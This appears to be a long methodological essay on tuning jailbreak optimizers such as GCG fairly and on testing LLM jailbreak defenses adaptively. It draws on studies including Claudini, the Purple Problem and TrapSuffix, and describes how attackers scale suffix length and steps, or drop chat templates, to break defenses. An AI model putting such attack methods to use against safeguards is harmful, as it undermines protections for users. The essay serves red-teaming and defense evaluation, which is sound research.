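Suppose that the possible configurations of an attack have success rates spread evenly from 20% to 60%. One configuration picked at random scores 40% on average. For rates spread evenly between $a$ and $b$, the expected best of $n$ random configurations is

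$$a+(b-a)\,\frac{n}{n+1}$$

| Trials | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected best ASR | 40.0% | 53.3% | 56.4% | 58.1% | 59.2% | 59.6% |

If researchers try 50 configurations of their own method and one of a competitor's, they would report a lead of about 19 points, on average, even if the two methods were identical. Matching the number of trials exactly matters much less once both methods have had a decent number, since going from 50 to 100 adds only 0.4 points. But this depends on good settings being common. If only one configuration in a hundred works well, 50 random trials miss it 60% of the time.

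Real success rates are rarely spread so evenly, but a tester can estimate the curve from trials that have already run. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, give a formula for this. With $N$ random trials whose scores, from lowest to highest, are $v_{(1)},\dots,v_{(N)}$, the estimated best of $n$ is

$$\hat{E}_n=\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_{(i)}\left[\left(\frac{i}{N}\right)^n-\left(\frac{i-1}{N}\right)^n\right]$$

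The term in square brackets is the chance that $v_{(i)}$ is the highest of $n$ random draws from the $N$ scores. If five trials scored 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60%, the expected best of two is 48%.

Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that this estimate is biased, and found that it tends to be too low. The formula allows the same trial to be drawn twice, so in the example the expected best of five is 55.8%, although the best of the five trials scored 60%. Averaging over every possible set of $n$ different trials avoids this and raises the expected best of two to 50%. But in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021) compared three estimators and found that the two biased ones led to the fewest wrong conclusions about which of two models was better. When $n$ is much smaller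 than $N$, the choice of estimator makes little difference.

All these estimates assume independent trials, as in random search. In Bayesian search, later trials depend on earlier ones, so *Claudini*'s tuning runs can't supply such a curve. A tester who wants one has to use random search or repeat the whole Bayesian search several times.

In *Show Your Work*, Dodge and colleagues used their formula to compare two ways of classifying the sentiment of short texts, with 50 random trials each. Logistic regression, a simple statistical method, had the higher expected accuracy with fewer than about ten trials, and a convolutional neural network did better with more. They also repeated a published comparison of four models on SciTail, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The simplest baseline needed an expected two trials to match its published accuracy, while the model the original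 paper proposed needed 20. With more trials, all four models did substantially better than their published scores. The original paper doesn't report how much tuning any of the models had, but these results are consistent with a baseline that got too little.

### Four rules and whom they favour

| Rule | What it measures | Whom it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Published defaults for all | performance with no further tuning | methods whose designers tuned them on a similar model and task, often the newest |
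| Equal numbers of trials | performance after a fixed number of attempts | methods with few sensitive settings, or with expensive trials |
| Equal tuning compute | performance that a team with fixed hardware can reach | methods with cheap trials |
| Self-tuning within the attack budget | performance on an unfamiliar model | methods that work with almost any settings or adjust them as they go |

The choice of tuning rule can greatly affect a comparison, as an invented example shows. Method A is not very sensitive to its hyperparameters, and its success rates are spread evenly from 35% to 55% across settings. Method B is more sensitive, with rates from 10% to 60%, and each of its trials takes four times as much computation. With their published settings, A scores 50% and B scores 58%, because B's designers tuned it on the model used in this comparison.

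| Rule | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Published defaults | 50% | 58% |
| 20 trials each | 54% | 58% |
| Compute for 20 trials of A | 54% | 52% |
| Random settings, with no tuning during the attack | 45% | 35% |

B wins under two of the rules and A under the other two. All four comparisons are correct, but they answer different questions.

Using published defaults requires no further tuning and is easy for others to check. It doesn't make the comparison fair, because someone else has already tuned those defaults, on some other model and usually by an unknown amount. Zou and colleagues chose GCG's settings in 2023 for the models of that year. The designers of a method published three years later chose its settings on newer models, perhaps the same ones they use for the comparison.

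Equal trials and equal compute amount to the same thing if every attack uses up the same FLOP budget and every trial covers the same number of targets. That was roughly the case in *Claudini*'s tuning of published methods. They come apart when papers fix the number of steps instead. A REINFORCE-GCG step takes about four times as much computation as a GCG step, so the computation for 100 trials of REINFORCE-GCG would pay for roughly 400 of GCG. The gap can be far wider. In Dodge and colleagues' sentiment experiment, training the neural network took 39 seconds and fitting the logistic regression took 1.56, so one trial of the network lasted as long as 25 of the simpler method. (The two ran on different hardware, which makes this a comparison of time and not of computation.)

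Trial counts are a poor measure of tuning effort when the tuners differ. *Claudini* sets its budget in experiments, with 100 for the coding agent and 100 per method for Optuna. Optuna tuned 25 methods, so it had 25 times as many experiments as the agent. But the agent could read and think without limit between experiments, so it's hard to say which did more tuning.

A rule that limits only total compute lets the tester run many short trials instead of a few full ones. In one of *Claudini*'s experiments, the agent developed attacks with 10¹⁵ FLOPs each, and the final test allowed 300 times as much. Short trials can lead to the wrong choice of settings if the best settings change with the compute budget. On the random-target benchmark, 10¹⁵ FLOPs would allow GCG between five and six steps with 512 candidates each, too few to replace even half of a 15-token suffix. Settings that do best over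 so few steps may not work well over 555.

Under the self-tuning rule, every configuration that an attack tries counts towards its budget for that prompt. GCG could give about 22 of its 555 steps (4%) to each of five configurations, then continue with the best one for the remaining 444. But 22 steps are barely enough to replace each of 15 tokens once, so the configuration that is ahead at that point may not be the one that would do best over a full run.

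Other methods can adjust their settings during a run. One agent-written attack in *Claudini* combines its best single-token swaps one by one, tests each combination and keeps the one with the lowest loss. These tests determine how many tokens change at each step, and they count against the attack's budget. But the attack also shrinks its batch on a schedule that the agent fixed beforehand. Any fixed number in the code can reflect tuning done outside the run, and no rule can remove all such numbers. Testing on models that the designers never used would at least reduce the benefit of that tuning.

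*Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) introduced AlgoPerf, a benchmark of training algorithms that covers both of these situations with two tracks. In one, an external search tunes each method within ranges that the method's designers submit. In the other, each method must do all its own tuning, and the time this takes counts toward its measured runtime.

### What happened when researchers tuned everything

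AdamW is the standard optimizer for training language models, and many papers have claimed that a new one is 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tuned and tested AdamW and ten alternatives in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*. They measured speed mainly by how much text a model must train on to reach a given loss.

They tuned every optimizer by coordinate descent, changing one setting at a time, keeping any improvement, and repeating until no change helped. They did this for six combinations of model size and training length. This is more thorough than a single pass over the settings, but it can still miss good combinations.

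Many earlier papers compared new optimizers against a weak baseline. Several used AdamW with a configuration published with GPT-3 in 2020. On a model with 100 million parameters, tuning only AdamW's learning rate made training up to twice as fast, a speedup as large as most of those claimed for the new optimizers. Against tuned AdamW, no alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast, and at 1.2 billion parameters the speedup fell to about 1.1 times.

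*Claudini* found something very similar for GCG. In both cases, tuning the old baseline removed much of the apparent progress, but a few newer methods kept a smaller lead.

Wen and colleagues also found that optimizers' rankings can change during a run. As training went on and the learning rate fell, the loss curves of different optimizers sometimes crossed more than once, so stopping early could lead to choosing the wrong optimizer. This is another reason to be careful with short tuning trials.

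Even thorough tuning didn't produce one ranking for all purposes. Another 2025 benchmark, by Semenov and colleagues, found that the optimizer Mars beat Muon. Wen and colleagues, who found the reverse, attribute the disagreement largely to batch size. Semenov and colleagues' most heavily tuned experiments used batches of at most 100,000 tokens, while Wen and colleagues' used at least 400,000, probably because the teams had different hardware. Wen and colleagues also tuned the learning rate more extensively on larger models. Rankings of jailbreak optimizers may similarly depend on the attack budget and the target model, even if the tester tunes every method equally.

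### Search ranges can decide the ranking

A tester who gives every method 100 trials must still choose which hyperparameter values to search. Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* that this choice may be the single most important factor behind the rankings in earlier papers.

Their main example is Adam, the predecessor of AdamW. Adam divides each weight's update by a number based on the size of recent gradients, plus a constant, usually small, called $\epsilon$, that prevents division by zero. If $\epsilon$ is very large, the divisor is nearly the same for every weight, and Adam behaves like an older method called momentum. A fully tuned Adam should therefore never do worse than fully tuned momentum.

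Earlier comparisons seemed to contradict this. A 2017 study by Wilson and colleagues found that Adam was less accurate than plain gradient descent on every task, but it tuned only the learning rate and its schedule, leaving $\epsilon$ and the other settings at their defaults. Choi and colleagues tuned all of them, with tens to hundreds of trials per task, and Adam never did worse than either older method. Some other researchers had chosen values of $\epsilon$ up to eight orders of magnitude away from the default, so a search close to the default would have missed them.

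Several GCG variants include GCG as a special case. MAC with zero momentum is ordinary GCG, so if tuned MAC did clearly worse than tuned GCG, the search probably failed or its range excluded zero. AttnGCG adds a loss term that rewards the model for attending to the suffix, and it should also reduce to GCG when that term's weight is zero. Yet in *Claudini*, tuned AttnGCG has a higher average loss than tuned GCG (3.68 versus 3.26). With five targets per model, the difference is only about one standard error, so it may be chance. If it isn't, either 100 trials weren't enough for AttnGCG or its search range left out the useful values. *Claudini* doesn't list the ranges that Optuna searched, but its code is public.

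Giving every method the same ranges doesn't solve the problem, because settings with the same name can mean different things. Wen and colleagues found that the best weight decay, a setting that shrinks a model's weights during training, was about 0.6 for an optimizer called Lion and 0.1 for AdamW. Learning rates of 10 and 160 produced equal steps in two versions of ADC. Choi and colleagues therefore chose a separate range for each optimizer:

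1. Run a first search over a wide range.
2. Narrow the range to the region that worked, and search again.
3. Check that the best value isn't close to an edge. If it is, the range is probably too narrow.

They also published the initial ranges. They concede that nobody can measure how much past experience shaped the choice of a range, and that such experience favours the methods researchers know best. GCG is the best-known jailbreak optimizer, so this bias partly offsets the usual neglect of baselines.

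A range can also be too wide. When *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* built ranges from settings that had worked on earlier tasks, two older methods needed much wider ranges than the newer ones, and random trials often landed on the many bad configurations in those ranges. In the same study, NadamW, a variant of AdamW, was the best of the tested methods when the search included a setting called $\beta_1$, but did only about as well as AdamW when $\beta_1$ was fixed at its default. Fixing a setting to save trials may therefore mean, in effect, testing a different method.

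Giving every method the same number of trials can also be unfair to methods with many settings. Suppose each setting works well in half of its range, and a configuration is good only if all its settings are. With three settings, one random configuration in eight is good, and 100 trials will almost certainly find one. With nine settings, only one in 512 is good, and 100 trials have an 18% chance of finding one. The effect is usually smaller in practice because only a few settings matter much, but it explains why a complicated method can lose after 100 trials and win after 1,000.

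Giving each method the same number of tuning trials is fair when the goal is to choose one to use, because the user would also have to deal with the more complicated method's tuning. When the goal is to learn which search is better at its best, tuning should continue until more trials barely improve either method, even if the complicated one needs more of them. Plotting each method's expected best result against the number of trials covers both cases.

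*Using a thousand optimization tasks to learn hyperparameter search strategies* (2020) avoids arbitrary search ranges by trying a short list of configurations that had worked well on some of its 1,162 training tasks. This was much more efficient than random search. Nobody seems to have built such a list for token-level optimizers, but a benchmark could offer ten or so GCG configurations that had worked on different open models for testers to try.

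### HarmBench and JailbreakBench

The main attempts to standardize jailbreak tests date from 2024. HarmBench provided a framework for comparing attacks and refusals, and JailbreakBench provided an open benchmark with 100 harmful requests. Both aimed to have papers use the same threat model, requests and scoring, so that their results would be comparable.

Neither HarmBench nor JailbreakBench ensures that competing methods are tuned equally. According to *AdversariaLLM*, HarmBench doesn't track attack budgets. JailbreakBench stores the settings needed to recreate a run, but these don't show how many others the researchers tried first. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge and colleagues raise the same objection to public leaderboards in language research.

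A shared benchmark can even spread a weak baseline. Hu and colleagues, for example, copied GCG's low score on Llama-2-7B from HarmBench's published results. If other papers copy such a score, each of their new methods will also look better than it is.

*AdversariaLLM* reports that by 2025 few new papers were using the existing frameworks to run their attacks, and most still relied on their own code. Beyer and colleagues blame software that is inflexible, unreliable and hard to learn, and academic incentives that give little credit for maintaining it. They also found that HarmBench's code often fails to filter out special tokens and other inputs that no user could send.

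*AdversariaLLM* includes the requests from both projects, and its companion package includes HarmBench's judge. In 2026, MLCommons, an industry consortium, published a separate methodology for benchmarking single-turn jailbreaks. So teams increasingly share requests and judges, but each team still decides for itself how much to tune.

Beyer and colleagues propose that new datasets include a small, fixed development set as well as the full test set. They intend it for quick experiments, but it would also suit tuning, because everyone could tune on the same requests without using the test set.

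### Tuned baselines for new methods

*Claudini* urges designers of new attacks either to compare against baselines tuned by autoresearch, in which an AI agent runs experiments in a loop, or to apply the same tuning to their own method. It warns that comparing against untuned defaults can overstate an attack's novelty.

The demand needs more careful wording. A designer could satisfy its literal wording by tuning a new method and comparing it with GCG at its defaults, which is the biased comparison that the paper is meant to prevent. Presumably the baselines should be tuned too.

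Comparing an untuned new method with tuned baselines is also biased, but the bias is against the new method, which is less harmful. Dodge and colleagues point out in *Show Your Work* that if the method with the smaller tuning budget wins, giving it more tuning wouldn't reverse the result. If it loses, the cause may be the method or the budget. A researcher short of compute could therefore tune only the baselines and still treat a win by the new method as good evidence.

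Using an agent as the tuner is a bigger problem because the tuned baseline may no longer be GCG. *Claudini*'s agents mostly merged parts of several published attacks. A merged baseline is suitable for a paper that claims to have the strongest attack, but not for one that claims a better way of choosing tokens, since the baseline could win because of momentum, restarts or some other addition. For the narrower claim, a conventional search should tune the same kinds of settings in both methods without changing their code.

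Default settings that work on many models are valuable, but a comparison with tuned baselines doesn't measure that value. Many testers have one model, little time and no wish to run 100 tuning trials. *Descending through a Crowded Valley* (2020) designed its comparison of training optimizers for people in that position, who don't know in advance which settings will work. On *Claudini*'s benchmark, TAO with its published settings does as well as GCG does after 100 tuning trials, so TAO is the better choice for someone who won't tune.

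But testing defaults on a single model can't show whether they work well in general or just happen to suit that model. The designers should fix the settings before the test, and the test should include models they didn't use to choose those settings. The comparison should also include tuned results next to the default ones. If a new method leads with default settings but not after tuning, its contribution is mostly the convenience of needing less tuning, which is useful but doesn't make it a better search method.

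### What a full comparison would cost

The cost depends on a handful of choices. Suppose that a comparison covers $m$ methods on $d$ models, with $n$ tuning trials per method and model, and that each trial attacks $t$ targets. The final test uses $h$ held-out targets and $s$ random seeds, and every method takes it twice, once with default and once with tuned settings. The number of attacks is

$$m\,d\,(n\,t + 2\,h\,s)$$

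The table assumes *Claudini*'s budget of 10¹⁷ FLOPs per attack, ten tuning targets, 100 held-out targets and three seeds. It also assumes that a graphics card performs 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs per second, about 40% of an Nvidia A100's rated peak, and rents for $2 an hour.

| Comparison | Attacks | FLOPs | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 methods, 1 model, 50 trials | 5,500 | 5.5 × 10²⁰ | 1,200 | $2,400 |
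| 5 methods, 5 models, 50 trials | 27,500 | 2.8 × 10²¹ | 6,100 | $12,000 |
| 25 methods, 5 models, 100 trials | 200,000 | 2.0 × 10²² | 44,000 | $89,000 |

The assumed speed seems about right. At that speed, an experiment with five targets would take 13 minutes on five A100s, and the experiments in *Claudini*'s run with GPT-5.5 averaged 19 minutes on the same number of cards. Attacks that stop early would reduce the GPU time needed, while larger models with proportionally larger budgets, slow judges and repeated tuning searches would increase it.

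Most research groups have enough compute to run the total for a paper with one new method and four baselines on one model. Running everything at default settings would take 1,500 attacks, so the comparison takes about 3.7 times as much compute with tuning. Tuning every published method on several models is a job for a benchmark's maintainers, not for each new paper.

Researchers can reduce the computation needed for tuning by running fewer trials. If good settings are common, 20 trials lose only about a point compared with 50. They can also reuse each other's tuning. If someone has already tuned the four baselines on the same model, with the same budget and development set, the tuning in the smallest comparison falls from 2,500 attacks to 500. Wen and colleagues saved computation by tuning every setting on small models to identify which ones needed to change with model size. They refined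 only those on mid-sized models, then extrapolated to the largest. Whether the best settings of jailbreak optimizers change as predictably is unknown, and ADC's poor results on models other than the one it was tuned on suggest they may not.

Leaving a baseline untuned doesn't always save the field money, because anyone who doubts the result has to pay for the tuning later. Similarly, Beyer and colleagues note that when each paper picks its own small subset of requests, later researchers have to rerun all the baselines.

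### What to report

Readers can't judge whether tuning was fair if a paper gives only the winning settings. Dodge and colleagues checked 50 random papers with experiments from a 2018 language-processing conference for *Show Your Work*. Of these, 74% reported the best settings, 14% the search strategy, 10% the number of trials and 8% the search ranges. Beyer and colleagues want conferences to make reporting rules for jailbreak research mandatory, and reviewers to reject papers that ignore them.

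For a comparison of token-level optimizers, a usable report of the tuning includes these items for every method, baselines included:

- Search ranges: the lowest and highest value of each setting, whether the search sampled it on a linear or a logarithmic scale, and which settings stayed fixed. Earlier ranges that the researchers abandoned belong here too.
- Trials: how many configurations ran, how the search chose them, and which score picked the winner. With random search, the paper can add the expected-best curve at no extra cost.
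- Tuning data: the models and targets used for tuning, and confirmation that none of those targets appear in the final test.
- Seeds: how many seeds each trial and each final test used, and whether the whole search ran more than once.
- Failed runs: how many trials crashed, ran out of memory or broke the rules, and whether they counted towards the limit. If 30 of a method's 100 trials crashed, it had only 70 chances to find good settings.
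- Total compute: the FLOPs spent on tuning and on the final test, listed separately. Manual experiments from before the official search count as well, and where nobody recorded them, the paper should give a rough estimate.

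## How much tuning a robustness claim needs

To compare two attack algorithms fairly, a tester gives both the same effort. A claim that a defended model is robust needs a different standard, because real attackers can keep trying after the defense's designers have stopped. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) calls robustness a negative goal, since a defense meets it only if no attack works. A tester therefore has to look for the strongest attack the claim covers and tune it to that defense.

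### What the strongest attack may use

A robustness claim's threat model limits which attacks can test it. Carlini and colleagues want the threat model to state the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, because otherwise there may be no experiment that could prove the claim wrong. They also assume that the attacker knows how the defense works, since designers can't count on keeping that secret. An attack outside the threat model can be useful research, but it doesn't refute the claim.

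Within the limits, a robustness test can use some practices that would make a comparison of algorithms unfair. If a tester finds a working suffix through a lucky random seed, or by continuing an earlier run, an attacker could find it too. The tester needs held-out prompts only to estimate how often the same procedure would succeed on new prompts.

Testers can also pool the results of several attacks. If $s_{j,a}$ is 1 when attack $a$ succeeds on prompt $j$ and 0 otherwise, the pooled success rate is

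$$\text{ASR}_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\max_a s_{j,a}$$

Suppose two attacks each succeed on 40 of 100 prompts, with 20 prompts in common. Each attack alone gives a success rate of 40%, but the model failed on 60% of the prompts. Combining the attacks' results also adds up the judge's false positives, so a tester who runs many attacks has to check the successes more carefully.

A threat model may also limit the attacker's computation, though Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, assume an attacker with plenty of it. In their view, a defense that a GPU cluster can break in 24 hours doesn't offer the kind of security that cryptography does. A robustness claim that holds only up to a stated compute limit is still testable, but it would be wrong to count tuning toward that limit, because one person can find good settings and publish them, and later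 attackers can use them without repeating the tuning.

### Two explanations for a failed attack

Suppose that working suffixes exist for a share $v$ of the prompts, and that a search finds one with probability $d$ when there is one to find. The expected success rate is then

$$E[\text{ASR}] = v \cdot d$$

A measured rate of 5% could come from a fairly robust model and a perfect search ($v = 5\%$, $d = 100\%$) or from a completely vulnerable model and a poor search ($v = 100\%$, $d = 5\%$). In the audit by Yang and colleagues, GCG with its usual starting suffix succeeded on at most about 7% of the prompts that had a working suffix.

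A defense can lower $d$ without changing $v$. The best-known example is gradient masking, which makes the model's gradients uninformative, so attacks that rely on them fail even though inputs that fool the model still exist. Human error has the same effect. Carlini and colleagues warn that attacks often fail only because someone applied them incorrectly in a way that could be corrected, and that such mistakes are very hard to catch.

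Published results sometimes show that the attack used to test a defense was faulty. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) re-examined Sabre, a defense for image classifiers. In Sabre's original evaluation, the classifier was more accurate under a 100-iteration attack than under a single-step attack. More iterations give an attack more chances to improve its result, so they shouldn't make it weaker, and the search was almost certainly at fault. According to the paper's full title, fixing one line of code breaks Sabre. The original evaluation also reported 30% accuracy under attack for an older defense when the correct figure was above 90%, which made Sabre look better by comparison.

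### From adaptive evaluation to AutoAttack

Carlini and colleagues argue that running existing attacks with default settings is never enough, however strong the attacks are. The attacks' designers adapted them to the defenses that existed at the time, so they may work badly on a new one. The tester should also evaluate the defense adaptively, by asking why it might be stopping an attack and changing the attack accordingly.

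*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) applied the principle to thirteen published defenses. For each one, the researchers read the original paper for reasons the defense might still be vulnerable, tested those hypotheses, and then developed their own attack. They don't claim the underlying techniques are worthless. Some versions may well improve robustness, but a convincing claim needs a strong adaptive test.

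Such work takes skill and time. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein reduced the manual work for image classifiers in 2020 with AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings and automatically checks whether they have converged. Two are versions of Auto-PGD, which follows the gradient and adjusts its own step size. The third looks for the smallest change that alters the classifier's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients, so it can expose a model that only masks its gradients. Researchers still use the suite. For instance, *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) ran it on 1,024 images per model and attributes its popularity to the fixed settings, the convergence checks and the variety of attacks.

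The search for better tests continued after AutoAttack, and two years later *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) proposed another automated method. By Carlini and colleagues' argument, surviving any fixed set of attacks is necessary but not sufficient to show that a defense is robust.

### Why language models have no accepted equivalent

Image classifiers are unusually convenient to attack. Pixel values can change by tiny amounts, so the gradient is a good guide to the next step. Researchers largely agree on how to limit the attacker, usually by a maximum change per pixel. An attack succeeds if the classifier outputs the wrong label, so no judge is needed.

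Language models offer none of this, and Nasr and colleagues note that small changes in wording can cause large, unpredictable changes in behavior. They describe existing automated attacks as slow, expensive and dependent on extensive hyperparameter tuning, and find that skilled people routinely do better. As a result, most defense papers either reuse a fixed set of old attack prompts or run a generic optimizer such as GCG on a low budget.

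Researchers attacked twelve recent defenses with gradient-based methods, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search and human testers, choosing for each defense the approach they expected to work best. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. The researchers checked the successes by hand, so a lenient judge probably doesn't explain the high rates. Against one defense, the search succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the defense and 95% with it.

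The study is strong evidence that the original tests were inadequate, but it doesn't isolate the effect of tuning, because the new attacks often used a different method as well as new settings and more computation. Nasr and colleagues still regard gradient-based attacks on language models as unreliable and generally recommend other kinds of attack, so a tester who spends months tuning GCG could miss weaknesses that those attacks would find.

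The comparison between human testers and automated search needs similar care. On a subset of the tests, human testers succeeded on every case and the automated search on 69%. But more than 500 people took part in the competition, and a case counted as a human success if any of them succeeded. The result supports using human testers, but it doesn't show that one expert outperforms one well-run search.

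### The Purple Problem and harder searches

Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, defined an unsafe output as one that contains the word "purple", which removed any doubt about the judge. They trained three small chat models to avoid the word, and the best versions avoided it on all 285 ordinary test questions. They then trained these models on questions with GCG suffixes attached, after which the models blocked every attack that used other suffixes from the same source.

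Those suffixes came from searches against the models before their extra training. When Kim and colleagues ran GCG again on the retrained models, the defense held on only 0% to 8.7% of questions. The search needed different settings for this result. The table gives the suffix length and number of steps that worked, as multiples of those that worked on the same model without the defense.

| Model | After fine-tuning | After further training on GCG suffixes |
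|---|---|---|
| Llama-IT | 5× length, 5× steps | 15× length, 23× steps |
| Vicuna | 5× length, 20× steps | 5× length, 10× steps |
| Llama-2-chat | 4× length, 15× steps | 6× length, 10× steps, without the chat template |

A tester who kept the settings from the undefended models would have made the search much less likely to succeed, and could easily have mistaken its failures for robustness. The multiples are only a rough guide, because Kim and colleagues looked for settings that worked easily, not the smallest ones that worked at all, and they changed length and steps together. The fall in steps for Vicuna may not be real, because the figure after fine-tuning is an average over 30 suffixes and the later figure is for a single best suffix.

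Llama-2-chat is the hardest case to interpret. With the normal chat template, GCG and manual attempts against the last version produced the word only in odd capitalizations, which the definition doesn't count. The defense failed only when the researchers removed the template during the search. Someone who runs the model on their own computer can do that, but a user of a hosted service normally can't. For the hosted case, it's unclear from the study whether the model was robust or the search was inadequate.

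### What the TrapSuffix tests support

In *TrapSuffix*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) fine-tune a model so that certain rare tokens attract a suffix optimizer. The search should then either get stuck on suffixes that produce harmless answers or find a working suffix that contains some of the rare tokens, which the defender can spot. To test whether a longer search would succeed, they run GCG for more steps against a defended Qwen-2.5-7B.

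| Steps | Candidates tested per prompt | Average loss | Reported ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 64,000 | 1.190 | 0% |
| 2,000 | 128,000 | 1.070 | 0% |
| 4,000 | 256,000 | 0.952 | 0% |

The second column assumes that the batch stayed at 64 candidates, the size the paper lists for GCG. If so, the longest run tested as many candidates as Zou and colleagues' original GCG setting. That is eight times the paper's default budget, but normal for 2023.

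Doubling the iterations didn't raise the success rate, so the result passes one of Carlini and colleagues' checks. However, the loss fell by about 0.12 with each doubling without levelling off, so the search hadn't converged. If the reported loss is an average per token, as is common in GCG code, 0.952 is also still high, because it gives a ten-token target a probability of less than one in ten thousand. At the same rate, the search would need about five more doublings, or well over 100,000 steps, to reach 0.35, the loss at which GCG with 64 candidates finished on undefended Llama-2-7B in Li and colleagues' tests. The test therefore supports only the conclusion that, on this model, running the same search for longer is a poor way to attack the defense.

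Du and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows some or all of the rare tokens and avoids them. The success rate was again 0% at every level of knowledge. This is their best adaptive evidence, because an attacker who avoids all the rare tokens leaves none to trace, so 0% means there were no jailbreaks at all. But the test used 25 prompts, and zero successes in 25 gives a 95% confidence interval from 0% to 13%. That interval accounts only for the choice of prompts, not for the quality of the search.

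Both adaptive tests used only GCG, which was weak on this model even without a defense, succeeding on 28% of prompts. JSAA, an attack that needs no gradients, succeeded on 94%. JSAA was also the only one of the five attacks that still succeeded on the defended Qwen model, at a rate of 5%.

The weakness of GCG also affects the paper's test of the defense's components. Without the defense, GCG succeeded on four of 25 prompts (16%). The complete defense and ten versions with parts removed all reduced this to 0%. Du and colleagues conclude that several components jointly suppress jailbreaks, but the same results would appear if the attack were so weak that almost any change to the model stopped it.

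Their definition of success also matters, because a jailbreak counts towards the ASR only if the suffix contains none of the rare tokens. Across three models and five attacks, 124 attempts produced jailbreaks, and 109 of them were traceable through these tokens. With 100 prompts for each combination, an ordinary success rate would be about 8%, compared with 1% under the paper's definition and 53% without a defense. (The abstract gives an average "below 0.01%", apparently because the table's 0.01, a fraction, was misread as a percentage.) Counting traced attacks as failures makes sense for a provider that inspects prompts and acts on what it finds, but it doesn't measure resistance to jailbreaks.

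The threat model in *TrapSuffix* lets the attacker choose the suffix length, the starting suffix, the update rule and all search settings. The adaptive tests vary only the number of steps and the attacker's knowledge of the rare tokens. They do not vary the batch size, shortlist size, suffix length, starting suffix or loss function, and they include no other optimizers. These gaps don't show that the defense would fail, and it is clearly effective against the attacks as Du and colleagues ran them. But the claim of robustness to adaptive attackers covers far more than they tested.

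### Fixed suites or tailored attacks

A fixed suite of attacks gives every defense the same test. It is easy to repeat, and the result doesn't depend on how clever or motivated the tester is. This independence matters because the people who test a defense often designed it. Carlini and colleagues say that these designers must switch their frame of mind completely and try as hard as they can to break their own defense.

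The main objection to a fixed attack suite is that designers can build a defense around it. The Purple Problem study found that a model trained against one attack may learn to resist that attack and little else. Nasr and colleagues ask designers not to treat even the attacks in their paper as targets. A fixed suite may also test some defenses more severely than others, because an attack that is best on one model can be much worse on another.

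Suppose a suite succeeds on 5% of prompts against defense A and 20% against defense B, and tailored attacks raise these rates to 90% and 30%. The suite ranks A as safer, while the tailored attacks suggest that B is much harder to break. But the tailored results don't establish a ranking if the tester spent a month on A and an afternoon on B. Nasr and colleagues accept this limit and say their results don't compare the twelve defenses with one another.

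Tests tailored to each defense and tests with fixed settings both give lower bounds on vulnerability. Tailored tests usually come closer to the true vulnerability, but results from fixed settings are easier to compare. A benchmark could get some of both advantages by fixing the tuning procedure instead of the settings. Every defense would face the same optimizers, search ranges and number of tuning trials, but the best settings could differ between defenses. AI agents that tune attacks might make the tuning less work and more uniform. A fixed procedure would still miss weaknesses that someone would think to look for only after studying the particular defense.

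A related dispute is whether testers should have more access than attackers do. Using Checkpoint-GCG, which relies on earlier versions of the model that outsiders usually lack, Yang and colleagues raised success rates against two defenses from near zero to as much as 96% and 100%. Strictly speaking, this doesn't refute a claim about ordinary attackers, but they argue that developers should test this way before release because nobody can predict what attackers will invent later. They also report that attackers without the extra access could exploit the weaknesses they found. Passing such an audit supports a defense more strongly than surviving only realistic attacks. If a defense fails, it still needs a check of whether attackers without the extra access can exploit the weakness before anyone calls it broken in practice.

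### Evidence of an adequate search

A low success rate is more convincing if the same attack works on the undefended model. If the attack succeeds on 95% of prompts without the defense and 2% with it, the defense has clearly changed something. If it succeeds on only 28% without the defense, the test provides almost no evidence about the defense's effect on the other 72%. But a search that works on the undefended model may still be too weak for the defended one, as the Purple Problem shows. Carlini and colleagues also suggest trying a new attack on defenses that others have already broken and on deliberately broken models, where the tester knows it should succeed.

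Loss curves can show that a search ended too early. If the loss is still falling at the last step, the tester should allow more steps or explain why the threat model rules them out. A flat curve is harder to interpret because it may mean no better suffix exists or the search is stuck in a local optimum. Some defenses, including TrapSuffix, are designed to weaken the link between low loss and harmful answers, so the tester should plot attack success as well as loss.

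Running the optimizer from several different starts helps detect local optima. If runs on the same prompt end at very different losses, most of them missed the best suffix the optimizer can find. Even if each independent start has a 26% chance of finding a working suffix, all ten out of ten starts will fail about 5% of the time, so a few failed restarts are weak evidence of robustness. Repeating one kind of start also can't rule out that a different kind would work.

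Testing an attack at increasing budgets shows whether its success rate has levelled off. The tests should continue well past the budget where the success rate flattens, and the tester should retune the other settings at the larger budgets. A success rate of 0% at every budget tested is weak evidence of a plateau, because the attack may start to succeed only at a larger budget.

Different attacks should also rank in a plausible order. For image classifiers, Carlini and colleagues expect gradient-based attacks to beat gradient-free ones on nearly every example, and they treat the reverse as strong evidence of gradient masking. This check works poorly for language models. In the TrapSuffix experiments, JSAA beat GCG by 66 points on a Qwen model with no defense, so the gap can't be due to a defense that masks gradients. More likely, GCG searched poorly or JSAA has advantages unrelated to gradients.

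No number of tuning trials proves that a model is robust. In Nasr and colleagues' words, an evaluation can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken". Failed attacks are stronger evidence of robustness when more capable people have tried, which is why Carlini and colleagues ask designers to release their code and the exact model they tested. Without these, outsiders have to rebuild a defense before they can test it. In one 2018 study of published defenses, rebuilding took the researchers five times as long as testing.
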